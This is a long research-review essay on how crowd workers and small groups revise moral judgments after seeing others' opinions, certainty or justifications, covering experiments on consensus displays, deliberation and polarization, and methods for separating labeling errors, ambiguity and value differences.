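Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, did collect a judgment before and after. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. One person hadn't told their partner that they were a millionaire. Each of the 2,159 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, judged two dilemmas, giving a verdict and a confidence rating on a four-point scale.

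Participants then saw one of three displays, none of which contained an argument. The first gave the percentages of Reddit users who agreed and disagreed with the participant. The second gave the percentage on each side who sounded certain, which a language model had estimated from the users' comments. The third combined the two. A control group instead chose a topic label for the dilemma and learned nothing about other people's views. Everyone then judged the dilemma again.

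Chen and colleagues call a judgment "weakened" if the person changed the verdict, or kept it with less confidence. Showing people how divided others were raised the weakening rate from 5.3% to 15.9%. In the table, every figure is a share of all the judgments in that group:

| Display | Changed verdict | Kept verdict, less confident | Total weakened | Kept verdict, more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
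| None (control) | 3.2% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Division of opinion | 8.9% | 7.0% | 15.9% | 11.8% |
| Certainty of each side | 6.6% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 9.9% |

A little over half of the 10.6-point rise came from changed verdicts and the rest from lost confidence. Among people who kept their verdict, 7.7% lost confidence, compared with 2.2% in the control group. A labeling project that records only labels would miss nearly half of the effect.

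Seeing how opinion was divided raised the rate of changed verdicts by 5.7 percentage points. In Ahmadi's experiment, showing seven opposing reasons rather than seven supporting ones raised it by about 5 points. The dilemmas and participants differed too much for a precise comparison, but the similar effects make it harder to attribute the changes in Ahmadi's experiment to the content of the reasons. Although Ahmadi's participants could not see how many people chose each option, a page of reasons for the other option may itself suggest that sensible people choose it.

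People weakened their judgments mostly when they learned they were in the minority. When shown only how opinion was divided, people in the minority weakened 27.3% of their judgments, compared with 7.9% for people in the majority. In Chen and colleagues' model, the odds of weakening a judgment were about six times as high when 70% of Reddit users disagreed with it as when 30% did. Showing workers vote counts during reconsideration could therefore weaken minority opinions before anyone has made an argument.

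The 15.9% also depends on the choice of dilemmas. The researchers deliberately favoured divisive ones, and in 105 of the 135, the smaller side had at least 30% of the votes. On items with a clearer majority, fewer workers would be in the minority, but each would face more opposition.

### The certainty of people who agree

The combined display might have shown a participant that 48% of users found the writer at fault, 88% of them with certainty, and that 52% found the writer not at fault, 65% of them with certainty. A participant who had said "at fault" would then have been in a slight minority, but one whose members were more often certain than the majority.

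When people saw only the certainty figures, their judgments weakened less often if like-minded users were more certain, and more often if opponents were. When people could also see how opinion was divided, a 20-percentage-point increase in like-minded users' certainty was still associated with about 28% lower odds of weakening, but opponents' certainty no longer had a clear association.

Chen and colleagues call this asymmetry "double-edged". Confident allies might help someone keep a well-founded minority view, but they might also keep that person from correcting a mistake. For moral items, nobody can determine which happens more often.

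The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than the evidence that the displays changed judgments. The researchers randomly assigned the displays, but each dilemma had its own certainty figures, and the dilemmas may have differed in other ways. The effect was significant for allies and not for opponents, but that doesn't prove that the two effects differ in strength. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The help for minorities is also hard to see in the raw rates. People in the minority weakened their judgments 18.1% of the time when their own side was at least as certain as the other, and 20.3% when it was less certain, a difference that could be chance. For people in the majority, the rates were 4.0% and 11.7%.

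Still, the finding fits the experiments in which people read reasons. On four of the five issues in the political study, people who read both sides switched less often than people who read only opposing reasons. A workflow that shows workers an argument for each side also supports the view they already hold, so it will probably produce fewer revisions than one that shows only opposing arguments. Whether that is good depends on whether the original view was justified.

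### Asked to look again

Some people change a moral judgment simply because someone asks for it twice. In Chen and colleagues' control group, 3.2% of verdicts changed within minutes, although participants had learned nothing new about other people's opinions.

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar step while building a dataset for testing how AI systems make moral judgments about pictures and text. Mechanical Turk workers saw an image and rated how acceptable various actions would be in that setting, from 1 to 5. A model that can process images also rated each action. If its rating differed from the worker's by at least one point, the software asked the worker to confirm or change their rating.

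Workers were asked to confirm a rating when it disagreed with the model's, which happened for 5,284 of the 21,977 scenarios. They changed 366 of those ratings, or 6.9%, without seeing any opposing reasons. No comparison group was asked to confirm ratings without such a disagreement, so the 6.9% could include second thoughts, deference to the software and corrected misclicks. Misclicks may be especially common here because a rating entered by mistake is more likely to differ from the model's. A worker could also change a rating by a single point, which is a smaller step than reversing a verdict. The figure is most useful as a warning that a moral labeling project can get a fair number of revisions without showing workers any arguments.

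Many such changes don't last. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Those who changed a judgment between the first and second were more likely than others to change it again between the second and third. Only a small part of the changes came from people who said they had changed their mind after further thought or a discussion. Asking workers again some days after they switch in response to a justification would help distinguish a new conviction from ordinary wavering.

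### The missing comparison

No published study of moral judgment seems to have used the full workflow, in which workers judge an item, write a justification, read one from a worker who disagreed, and judge the item again. Stanley et al. and Ahmadi used prepared lists of reasons. The 2017 experiments used justifications from real participants but did not collect a first judgment. Chen et al. measured revision carefully but left out the reasons, and they leave a comparison with argument-based deliberation to future work.

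A study that fills this gap needs a control group that learns about the disagreement without reading a reason. After the first judgment, the researchers could assign workers at random to one of three versions of the reconsideration step:

- **Second look:** the worker judges the item again with no new information.
- **Bare disagreement:** the worker learns that a colleague chose the other label.
- **Disagreement with a reason:** the worker learns the same thing and also reads the colleague's justification.

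Suppose 3% of workers change their label when they are only asked again, 9% when they are also told of a disagreement, and 12% when they are also shown the opposing reason. Researchers who ran only the third group would report that justifications changed 12% of moral labels, when the reason itself accounts for only 3 percentage points. Schaekermann and colleagues used similar controls for their relation task, where they could also check the answers.

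All three groups should write a justification before reconsidering. If only one group did, the writing alone could make its later judgments differ. Ng, Luke and Gawronski found in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* that people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral norms when they judged dilemmas. The experiments didn't control which reasons people thought of, as PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* notes, so it is unclear what kind of reasoning caused the effect.

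The group told only that others disagree should also get the same impression of how many people disagree, and how sure they are, as the group shown reasons. A justification that begins "this is obviously wrong" conveys its author's certainty as well as a reason, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that certainty can matter even without an argument. Researchers could ask each justification's author for a confidence rating and show it to both groups.

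Such a study would need about 1,600 independent judgments in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 9% and 12%. Chen and colleagues had about 1,070 per group, which was plenty for their larger effect but would be too few for this one.

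## What happens when small groups discuss a moral question?

Small groups often agree on an answer to a moral question within minutes. The group's answer tends to be close to the median of the members' initial answers, and members don't always keep that answer once they are alone. The experiments used conference audiences, students and survey panels rather than crowd workers. But the participants could reply to each other, unlike the people in Ahmadi's study, who read prepared lists of reasons.

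### Two minutes to agree

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, ran their experiment from the stage at two public events. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 3,288 people in groups of three judged four cases:

- a brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and keep it secret
- parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family
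- a couple end a pregnancy in the 20th week, where this is legal and safe
- researchers delete an AI program that seems self-aware and has asked them not to

At the 2017 TED conference in Vancouver, 582 people judged the AI case and a company that lets parents choose embryos for traits such as height and intelligence.

Participants first rated the conduct individually, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), and rated their confidence on a similar scale. Each trio then had two minutes per case to agree on a number, or to write an X if they couldn't. The speakers told the trios that agreeing brought no advantage. In Buenos Aires, participants then rated every case again individually.

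Opinions were far apart at the start, with 34% to 56% of people choosing 0 or 10, depending on the case. Still, judging by the sample sizes in Navajas and colleagues' tests, the Buenos Aires groups agreed in about 73% of their discussions. That figure includes groups whose members already held similar views, and groups were less likely to agree the further apart their highest and lowest ratings were. The 0-to-10 scale also makes agreement easier than a yes-or-no label would, because three people who chose 0, 5 and 10 can write down 5 even if none of them has persuaded the others.

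### The confident person in the middle

A group of three could agree because two members outvote the third, or because a member with a middling view brings the other two together, which Navajas and colleagues call mediation. If majorities decide, a group whose answers are 0, 9 and 10 should agree more readily than one whose answers are 0, 5 and 10, whereas mediation should make the second group agree more readily.

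The researchers measured how lopsided a group was by dividing the distance between its mean and median ratings by the standard deviation. The group with ratings of 0, 5 and 10 scores 0, and the group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10 scores 0.48, the highest value in the data. At both events, less lopsided groups agreed more often, even after accounting for how far apart the members were.

Groups also agreed more often when the middle member was confident and the member with the lowest rating was unsure. Navajas and colleagues call confident people with moderate views "confident grays". Moderates were usually less confident than people at the extremes, but 29% of those who chose a 5 rated their confidence 8 or higher.

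When a group agreed on a rating, that rating depended most on the middle member's first rating, especially if that member was confident. Navajas and colleagues count this as further evidence of mediation, but majority rule would produce much the same pattern. In a group whose first ratings were 0, 9 and 10, for example, the middle member belongs to the majority.

The result about lopsided groups has another possible explanation. In a control experiment, 98 students rated the cases twice without discussing them, and their ratings drifted slightly towards the middle. When the researchers sorted these students into imaginary trios, the evenly spaced trios converged a little more. Imaginary trios with a confident middle member did not converge more, so the confidence result is better evidence that mediation happened.

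Discussion changed private opinions too. Among people with extreme views, 45.5% changed their rating after talking, compared with 12.8% in the control experiment. In groups that agreed, the later private rating of a member at one end gave about twice as much weight to their own first rating as to the rating at the other end. In groups that didn't agree, the opposite member had no detectable influence. The 45.5% is not directly comparable with the 7% who switched after reading opposing reasons in Ahmadi's study, because it includes changes as small as a move from 10 to 9, whereas Ahmadi counted only people who reversed their choice.

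### Moving further out

Discussion can also make a group more extreme. This is called group polarization, and it happens when a group's average moves further in the direction it already leaned. Suppose three people rate how acceptable it is for a father to read his teenage daughter's messages, and they choose 6, 7 and 8 on the scale from 0 to 10. Their average is 7, on the "acceptable" side of the midpoint. If they privately choose 7, 8 and 9 after talking, the average rises to 8 and the group has polarized. The group has depolarized if they choose 5, 6 and 7 instead, because the average moves toward the midpoint.

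One explanation is that members hear new arguments. A group that leans towards "acceptable" probably knows more reasons for that judgment than against it, and each member may know a different one. For example, one might have thought of strangers online, another of the father's legal responsibility, and the third of a threat at the girl's school. After talking, each member knows all three reasons.

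The other explanation is social comparison. People want the group to think well of them, so the person at 6 moves up after learning that the others are at 7 and 8, whether or not they give a reason. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by showing some people the arguments without the ratings and others the ratings without the arguments. The 2017 experiments with the dog and lifeboat stories used roughly the second method, and a count of opinions alone changed people's ratings. New arguments therefore can't be the full explanation, although people may also treat a count as evidence about what is right.

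In Buenos Aires, Navajas and colleagues found that groups polarized no more often than they moderated. The group average moved away from the midpoint in 41.1% of discussions, towards it in 42.5%, and stayed the same in the rest. Moves towards the midpoint were larger on average (1.49 points against 1.11), but the net move across all discussions was only about 0.2 points towards it. Students who talked to nobody moved towards the midpoint by a similar amount, so discussion itself may not have had a moderating effect.

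A group can polarize without new arguments or a wish to impress. If its members start at 0, 9 and 10 and settle on 9, their average rises from 6.3 to 9, even though the member at 10 has become more moderate.

Small groups can each reach agreement without making the whole crowd less divided. For example, one trio might give ratings of 1, 1 and 9, and another 1, 9 and 9. If each adopts its majority's view, both groups become unanimous, but the six people are still split evenly between 1 and 9. Something like this may have happened in Buenos Aires. After discussion, the spread of private ratings across the audience grew in three of the four cases, while *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports that members' private ratings became more similar within each group. A requester who collected one agreed label per group could easily mistake agreement within groups for agreement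 across the crowd.

### What people said

Ratings alone can't show which remarks changed people's minds. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from a 2021 online event involving 38 American colleges and universities. In 116 small groups, 617 people discussed eight proposals, including a wealth tax and a national popular vote for president. These are policy questions, though people often argue about them in moral terms.

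The language model GPT-4 scored 6,232 statements from 1 to 5 for justification and for novelty. Its successor GPT-4o marked whether each statement opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2). The researchers then compared each group's average scores with the change in its members' average opinion (on a 0-to-10 scale).

Opinions moved towards the side that people had supported aloud. When a group's statements had average justification scores, an extra half-unit of support was associated with a shift of 0.8 points. The model's estimate of this shift is about 1.0 points when the scores are one point higher and about 0.6 when they are one point lower.

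People who have already changed their minds may say so, which would mean that the shift caused the supportive talk. To check this, Goyal and colleagues looked separately at people who had said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of a group. These silent participants' opinions also moved with the discussion, and good justification again strengthened the link. But this event had no control group, and something else about a group could have produced both the talk and the shift.

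GPT-4 scored justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a vivid but misleading story would have scored well.

Novelty showed no significant effect, which seems to count against the new-arguments explanation of polarization. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval that includes an effect nearly as large as the one for justification. The score also measured whether a statement was new to the conversation, not whether it was new to the listeners, who may already know an argument that nobody has mentioned.

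Goyal and colleagues also analysed two larger events, one on safety in virtual worlds and one on generative AI. Here they had control groups, whose members answered both surveys but took no part in the event. The researchers measured disagreement by the variance of people's answers:

| Event | Group | Questions on which disagreement grew | Median change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worlds | Discussed | 28 of 71 | −4.0% |
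| Virtual worlds | Surveys only | 2 of 71 | −6.8% |
| Generative AI | Discussed | 4 of 44 | −9.3% |
| Generative AI | Surveys only | 1 of 44 | −5.8% |

The control group, who answered twice without any discussion, converged on nearly every question. Participants in the virtual-worlds event typically converged less than the control group, and those in the generative AI event converged more. Without a control group, discussion would have appeared to bring people together at both events.

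The researchers also measured how often two people swapped places, with the more favourable one becoming the less favourable. In the virtual-worlds event, the median rates imply that about 38% of pairs swapped among people who took part and 35% among those who didn't. In the other event, the figures were 34% and 31%. Goyal and colleagues see the extra swaps as a sign that people reconsidered instead of drifting together. The difference appeared on over 90% of the questions, but it amounts to only two or three pairs in every hundred. Participants had also read briefing materials and heard experts, so conversation may not explain the whole difference.

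### Sacrificing one to save several

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people only by harming another. Philosophers call a choice utilitarian if it aims at the best total outcome, even if it breaks a moral rule. In *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, Keshmirian (2021) tested whether groups accept utilitarian choices more readily than individuals do, and whether any difference lasts.

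In the first experiment, 73 people in Munich rated 16 decisions from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Some involved killing one person to save others, and some were milder, such as lying to collect money for people in need. Groups of four or five then discussed eight of the decisions for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating. Finally, everyone rated all 16 decisions again, alone.

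The groups were slightly more accepting than their members had been alone. Their agreed ratings averaged 4.25, compared with 3.99 for the members' first ratings of the same cases. When members answered alone again, their ratings returned to the original level, so they seem to have accepted a shared answer that they didn't personally hold.

A second experiment, with 70 people on video calls, gave less clear results. Ratings averaged 3.87 when people answered alone, 4.11 in groups, and 4.01 when they answered alone again. The increase in groups was significant, but the final average didn't differ significantly from either earlier one. Keshmirian describes the effect as short-lived in both experiments, but the averages in this one are also compatible with people keeping about half of the shift.

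Keshmirian's explanation is that being in a group reduces the stress of approving of breaking a moral rule. Participants did report less stress after the group stage than before it, but they reported even less after the final private stage. If lower stress explained their ratings, the ratings should have been most utilitarian at that final stage. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* supports a different explanation. Groups in that study gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but cared just as much about moral rules.

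Another study found a shift in the opposite direction. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) asked 119 female students in Japan whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway train from five people to one. With five seconds to decide, 52.9% said yes. That fell to 43.7% when they could take their time, and to 37.0% when they answered alone after about five minutes of group discussion. More than half of the fall therefore came before the discussion, and without a control group it is unclear whether the rest would have happened without it.

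Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, found a similar tendency among young adults in China. When deciding alone, 45.5% chose to pull the lever, compared with 35.5% in groups of three, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.073). Adolescents chose about the same alone and in groups. The studies differ in their dilemmas, procedures and countries, so culture may not explain the conflict. Whatever the cause, a requester has no good basis for predicting which way discussion will shift a crowd's answers.

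### From a conversation to a few lines of text

Paid workers who exchange written reasons see much less of each other's thinking than people in a discussion group do. In the event with transcripts, a group heard about 14 statements on each proposal, and each speaker had up to 45 seconds. A MicroTalk worker reads one short justification. The people who listened without speaking are the closest match to such a worker, and they did change their opinions, so reading alone could plausibly have an effect, though probably a smaller one.

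Anonymity should weaken the social pressure. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, people judged someone's moral character in private, then again in front of others who were secretly working with the researchers, and went along with them 43% of the time. A worker who reads a stranger's paragraph and answers privately, like an expert in a Delphi study, has less reason to give in. The short-lived agreement in Munich is therefore mainly a concern for workflows that ask a group for a joint label, which should also collect a private label afterwards.

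Money could have the opposite effect. Navajas and colleagues' audiences gained nothing by agreeing, whereas Schaekermann and colleagues' workers could earn a bonus. Moral items have no gold answer to limit what a group can settle on, so such a bonus would mostly encourage compromise. Workers who fear that a requester will reject unusual answers may also prefer a safe label to an honest one.

Mediation can't work when two people choose between "acceptable" and "wrong", because neither can take a middle position. A requester could instead have workers rate on a scale, then show them a reason from someone who gave a moderate rating with high confidence. Nobody seems to have tested this with written justifications.

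Group polarization is also unlikely when every worker reads only the opposing side, because workers don't accumulate arguments for the side they already favor. But this workflow can shrink the majority even when both sides' reasons are equally persuasive. Suppose 80% of workers call an action acceptable, and one in ten on each side switches after reading an opposing reason. Out of every 100 workers, the majority loses eight and gains two, so its share falls to 74%.

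## How can error, ambiguity and a difference of values be told apart after workers have argued?

A requester who knows why workers kept or changed their labels can often tell error, ambiguity and a difference of values apart, though no single test separates them. Asking people to recheck their own reasons exposes many errors, and adding missing context reduces some ambiguity. Researchers usually infer a difference of values from the disagreement that remains, so that diagnosis is the least certain of the three.

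Workers may disagree about a father who reads his teenage daughter's messages. A worker who thinks she is an adult has made an error. If the item doesn't say how much he read, it is ambiguous, and two workers may imagine different conduct. If they imagine the same conduct, but one puts her safety first and the other her privacy, they differ in values.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two labels are equally likely and five workers are each right 70% of the time. If all five independently choose the same label, the odds that it is right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four of them followed the first, the odds are still those for one worker, about 2.3 to 1.

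Workers who have exchanged reasons usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose their first labels split three to two, everyone reads an opposing reason, and the two in the minority switch. If *c* is the correction rate and *m* the misleading rate, the odds that the unanimous label is right are

(0.7/0.3) × (c/m)² × ((1 − m)/(1 − c))³

The first factor comes from the majority's lead of one vote, the second from the two workers who switched, and the third from the three who kept their label after reading a reason against it. The same unanimous result can mean very different things:

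| Correction rate | Misleading rate | Odds that the unanimous label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 47 to 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.7 to 1 |

In the second row, workers switch to wrong labels as readily as to right ones, so a unanimous vote is no stronger evidence for a label than the original three-to-two split. In the third row, the label is more likely wrong than right, even though all five workers now support it.

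If the two workers who switched read the same justification, their switches are closer to one observation than two. Counting only one switch lowers the odds in the first row to about 18 to 1.

This calculation takes a minute if the requester has stored the first labels as well as the final ones and has some gold items for estimating the two rates. On a moral item, there is no right answer for the formula to estimate, so agreement shows what these workers were willing to accept after this exchange.

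### Asking people to recheck their own reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a direct way to tell errors from legitimate differences. Four annotators, at least three of them computational linguistics students, read pairs of short texts and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false, or left it open. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

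In one text, a newspaper price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents". Annotators had to decide what this implied about a claim that the price could be as much as $5. One annotator had labeled the claim false because the text mentions cents, not dollars. On rereading, that annotator rejected the explanation because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. Two of the three colleagues accepted the explanation.

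Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still approve of their own explanations for it. By this definition, annotators identified their own errors on 188 of the 500 items. Removing these labels left much of the disagreement in place, reducing the average number of different labels per item from about 1.8 to 1.5.

Agreement also rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only explanations that most of an annotator's colleagues approved raised it to 0.69. Part of this further increase is automatic, because the filter removes labels that colleagues reject. A requester who used colleagues' approval to find errors would therefore risk removing unpopular but considered judgments, so the self-check is more useful here.

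The self-check can still miss errors, because someone who misunderstands the guidelines will probably approve their own mistake. It can also count valid labels as errors. Annotators saw their colleagues' explanations next to their own, so some may have abandoned a defensible label because it looked unusual. On a moral item, a person who withdraws a label may have reconsidered their values rather than noticed a mistake. The check took each annotator about 15 hours on top of the original 26.

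### Context for ambiguity, discussion for disagreement

In the Judgment Sieve workflow, Chen and Zhang tried to separate ambiguity from disagreement before choosing a remedy. Each rater gave the lowest and highest scores they would accept for an item, instead of a single score.

The average width of the ranges gives the item's ambiguity score, because an unsure rater accepts more values. The disagreement score depends on how little the ranges overlap. Wide ranges tend to overlap by chance, so Chen and Zhang subtract the overlap that their width would lead them to expect. Here are three invented items, with two raters each and a scale from 0 to 1:

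| The two ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2–0.8 and 0.2–0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.4–0.6 and 0.4–0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

A negative disagreement score means the raters agree more than they would by chance. If the raters had given only the midpoint of each range, each of the three items would have averaged 0.5.

The workflow adds context to ambiguous items and sends disputed ones to a group for discussion. If an item is both, it gets context first, since discussion often fails when people lack information. The group's task is to write a guideline that would prevent similar disputes, so it doesn't have to agree on a label.

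Chen and Zhang tested the two remedies by having Mechanical Turk workers rate 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 Wikipedia discussion comments for toxicity. A baseline group saw only the items. A second group also saw context, either an example sentence for each word or the comment the writer was replying to. A third group saw the original items with extra guidelines.

In Chen and Zhang's third condition, "deliberation", raters used guidelines proposed by other workers who had discussed the items live. The researchers chose six of these guidelines for word pairs and five for toxicity, including one that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. The raters themselves didn't deliberate or reconsider labels after reading a colleague's reason, so the experiment tests rules that came out of discussion.

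Each remedy helped with the problem it was meant for:

| Change from baseline | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous items, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed items, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |

These figures cover the top tenth of the items, only five per task. Extreme items also tend to look less extreme when new people rate them, even if nothing else changes. This effect can't easily explain the whole result, because new people also rated the same items under the other remedy, which brought no significant improvement.

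The evidence for sorting items between the remedies is weaker. Chen and Zhang simulated this sorting by using each item's ratings from the condition the rule would have chosen. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. Giving context for every item reduced ambiguity but increased average disagreement by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for toxicity, though neither increase was significant by their standard.

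Ambiguity can also look like disagreement in the scores. "Bank" and "money" seemed clearly related until raters saw the sentence "He sat on the bank of the river", which made the pair more ambiguous. If one rater thinks only of a financial bank and another only of a riverbank, both will give narrow ranges that are far apart, and the item will look like a dispute between two people who understand it. Two workers who imagine different conduct by the father would produce the same pattern.

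Guidelines can also hide a difference of values. If a new rule classifies attacks on a policy as harmless, a rater who considers such an attack toxic has to mark it as harmless anyway. Disagreement falls, but the rater's opinion may not have changed.

Revolt, which Joseph Chee Chang, Saleema Amershi and Ece Kamar built in 2017, lets the requester decide how to label disputed items. Workers first label the items, and unanimous labels stand. When workers disagree, they write short explanations, read one another's, and sort the disputed items into named groups. The requester then chooses a label for each group.

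Workers labeling shark photographs, for instance, might disagree about whether a plastic shark counts. They would explain their assumptions and put the item in a group called "toys". The requester could exclude all toys with one decision, and someone with a different purpose could later include them without paying for new labels. Chang, Amershi and Kamar found that this method produced good labels without detailed guidelines, though it cost more at the start than ordinary labeling. It was also cheaper and more accurate than a version in which workers didn't collaborate.

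For moral items, Revolt's groups could separate "secret checks after a warning" from "secret checks without one", which would reduce ambiguity. The requester would then choose a label for each group, and so openly decide a moral question that they have no special authority to settle.

### What stays disputed

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, studied disagreements by having annotators classify their own. Three expert annotators had read English Reddit comments and filled in a form about what each one implied, such as who it was about and whether it described their behaviour or some harm to them. For 47 comments, they later compared their answers, corrected mistakes and decided why the remaining answers differed. The published percentages imply these results for the implied message as a whole:

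| Result | Comments |
|---|---|
| Same answers from the start | 2 |
| Same answers after correcting errors | 3 |
| Different answers that were all correct | 15 |
| Different readings that the annotators considered valid | 17 |
| Disagreement that fitted none of these categories | 10 |

If several explanations applied to a comment, the table counts it in the lowest row that fits.

One comment linked an earthquake in Turkey to President Erdogan's retreat from secularism. One annotator took its main message to be that Muslim Turks had suffered harm, another that Erdogan had behaved badly, and the third that the government had behaved badly. The comment implies all three, so an agreement score would record a conflict although the annotators didn't disagree.

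The small number of disputes due to error alone is encouraging, but the annotators were experts who had already agreed that all 47 comments had a toxic implication. Schouten and colleagues therefore left out arguments about whether a comment was toxic at all, which are closer to moral disputes. The 17 "valid" disagreements mostly came from different interpretations of the comment, so they are better evidence of ambiguity than of conflicting values. The annotators were also judging their own work, and calling a colleague's answer defensible is easier than calling it wrong.

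In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, to look for differences in where people draw a moral line. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their label. The workers didn't exchange reasons, so the data show only their disagreements before any argument. In 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (43%), the workers were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

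The researchers then measured the overlap between the words workers had highlighted on such posts, dividing the number of words both workers had marked by the number either had marked. If two workers mark four words each and have three in common, the overlap is 3/5, or 60%. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap above 50%, and some had marked exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that these workers saw the same evidence but applied different thresholds for hate.

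Pairs of workers who chose different labels overlapped by 59% on average in the words they highlighted. This is good evidence that most of them hadn't overlooked the offending words, but weaker evidence that their values differed, because pairs who chose the same label overlapped about as much (57%). Any two people will probably highlight an obvious slur, even if one has misunderstood the definition of hate speech or clicked the wrong button. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three workers per post they can't separate different thresholds from noise.

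Written justifications would help because they can show which definition a worker is using. If a worker writes "It's an insult, but it doesn't target a group," a requester can check the definition behind that answer against the guidelines. If two workers use the same definition and agree about what the post means, but still disagree about whether it is bad enough, a difference of values becomes much more likely.

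### One label or several?

After a discussion, a requester can publish one label per item or all the workers' labels. Many uses require a single label. Someone testing a medical chatbot, for example, has to decide whether a passage contains a factual error. A vote can preserve mistakes that a discussion would expose. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes medical experts who reviewed disputed passages, read the comments on the suspected errors and then explicitly revised their judgments. The purpose was to find out whether annotators had missed information, chosen a wrong label or really disagreed.

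Discussion can also bring out reasons that people would otherwise leave unstated. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026), peacebuilders who labeled polarizing and hateful posts consistently considered their sessions on disputed labels among the most valuable parts of the project. Colleagues with different professional backgrounds sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same post and had to explain why.

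*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that consensus labels erase minority judgments. Requesters often treat high agreement as a sign of quality, but they can raise agreement by removing dissenters. The review cites research in which changing the composition of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about toxic comments, so the consensus depends partly on who does the labeling.

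Those who want a single standard rightly point out that some minority labels are mistakes. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* found their own errors on more than a third of the items, and preserving those labels would present mistakes as points of view. Critics of consensus can answer that some workers change their labels only because they give in, especially when they depend on the requester's approval. An anonymous self-check a month later meets this objection better than a live discussion, because nobody is waiting for the worker to concede.

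The two sides disagree less about discussion itself. *The Consensus Trap* recommends structured discussion and shared reasons, and argues that only deliberation among local experts can resolve disputes about hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement can reach 71%. Its reviewers also discussed their disagreements about which papers to consider until they reached consensus. They needed a yes or no for each paper, as the chatbot's tester does for each passage.

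They object mainly to treating the outcome as a fact and discarding the judgments behind it. The objection is sound, and the requester can meet it at little cost by storing the labels it has already paid for.

Keeping individual labels doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate model. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on HateXplain's majority labels and another on individual workers' labels. On disputed posts, the first was right 58% of the time and the second 55%. But when the models misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, the second model's average confidence was 50%, compared with 71% for the first. This lower confidence could help a moderation team decide which posts a person should check.

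The amount of disagreement also depends on how the requester presents the task. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people rated how harmful ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender were. Some first talked to a chatbot about their own experiences, and the chatbot turned the conversation into a short personal narrative. Their ratings varied more, with an average entropy of 2.05 bits compared with 1.88 for people who did not do this (the maximum for five options is 2.32). The wider spread would be worse for a requester who wants workers to apply a rule consistently, but might be better for one who wants to know how different readers react.

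The researchers wrote the posts to divide readers, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary material. But one part of their procedure would suit many projects. After labeling, participants saw other people's labels and reasons, then explained what in their own background had led them to read the post differently, without having to resolve the disagreement.

### A record of one moral item

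A useful record contains each worker's first label, justification and revised label, their reason for keeping or changing it, and a flag for disputes that remain unresolved. Here is an invented item: "A school warns parents that a stranger has been messaging pupils. A father secretly reads his 14-year-old daughter's messages. Is this acceptable or wrong?" Each of five workers reads one opposing justification before choosing again:

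| Worker | First label | Justification | Revised label | Reason for keeping or changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | "The warning gives him a good reason to check." | Acceptable | "Her safety matters more than her privacy." |
| 2 | Wrong | "She's an adult, so it's none of his business." | Acceptable | "I missed that she's 14." |
| 3 | Wrong | "Doing it secretly betrays her trust." | Wrong | "The danger is real, but he should have asked her." |
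| 4 | Acceptable | "He's only looking for the stranger." | Wrong | "It doesn't say that. He may have read everything." |
| 5 | Wrong | "He's spying on her." | Acceptable | "The other person sounded surer than me." |

The majority has switched from "wrong" to "acceptable", by three to two each time. The workers' reasons show that worker 2 corrected an error, worker 4 noticed an ambiguity, and worker 5 gave way to someone else's confidence. If the requester had stored only the labels, the switch would look like a modest success for the argument in favour of checking.

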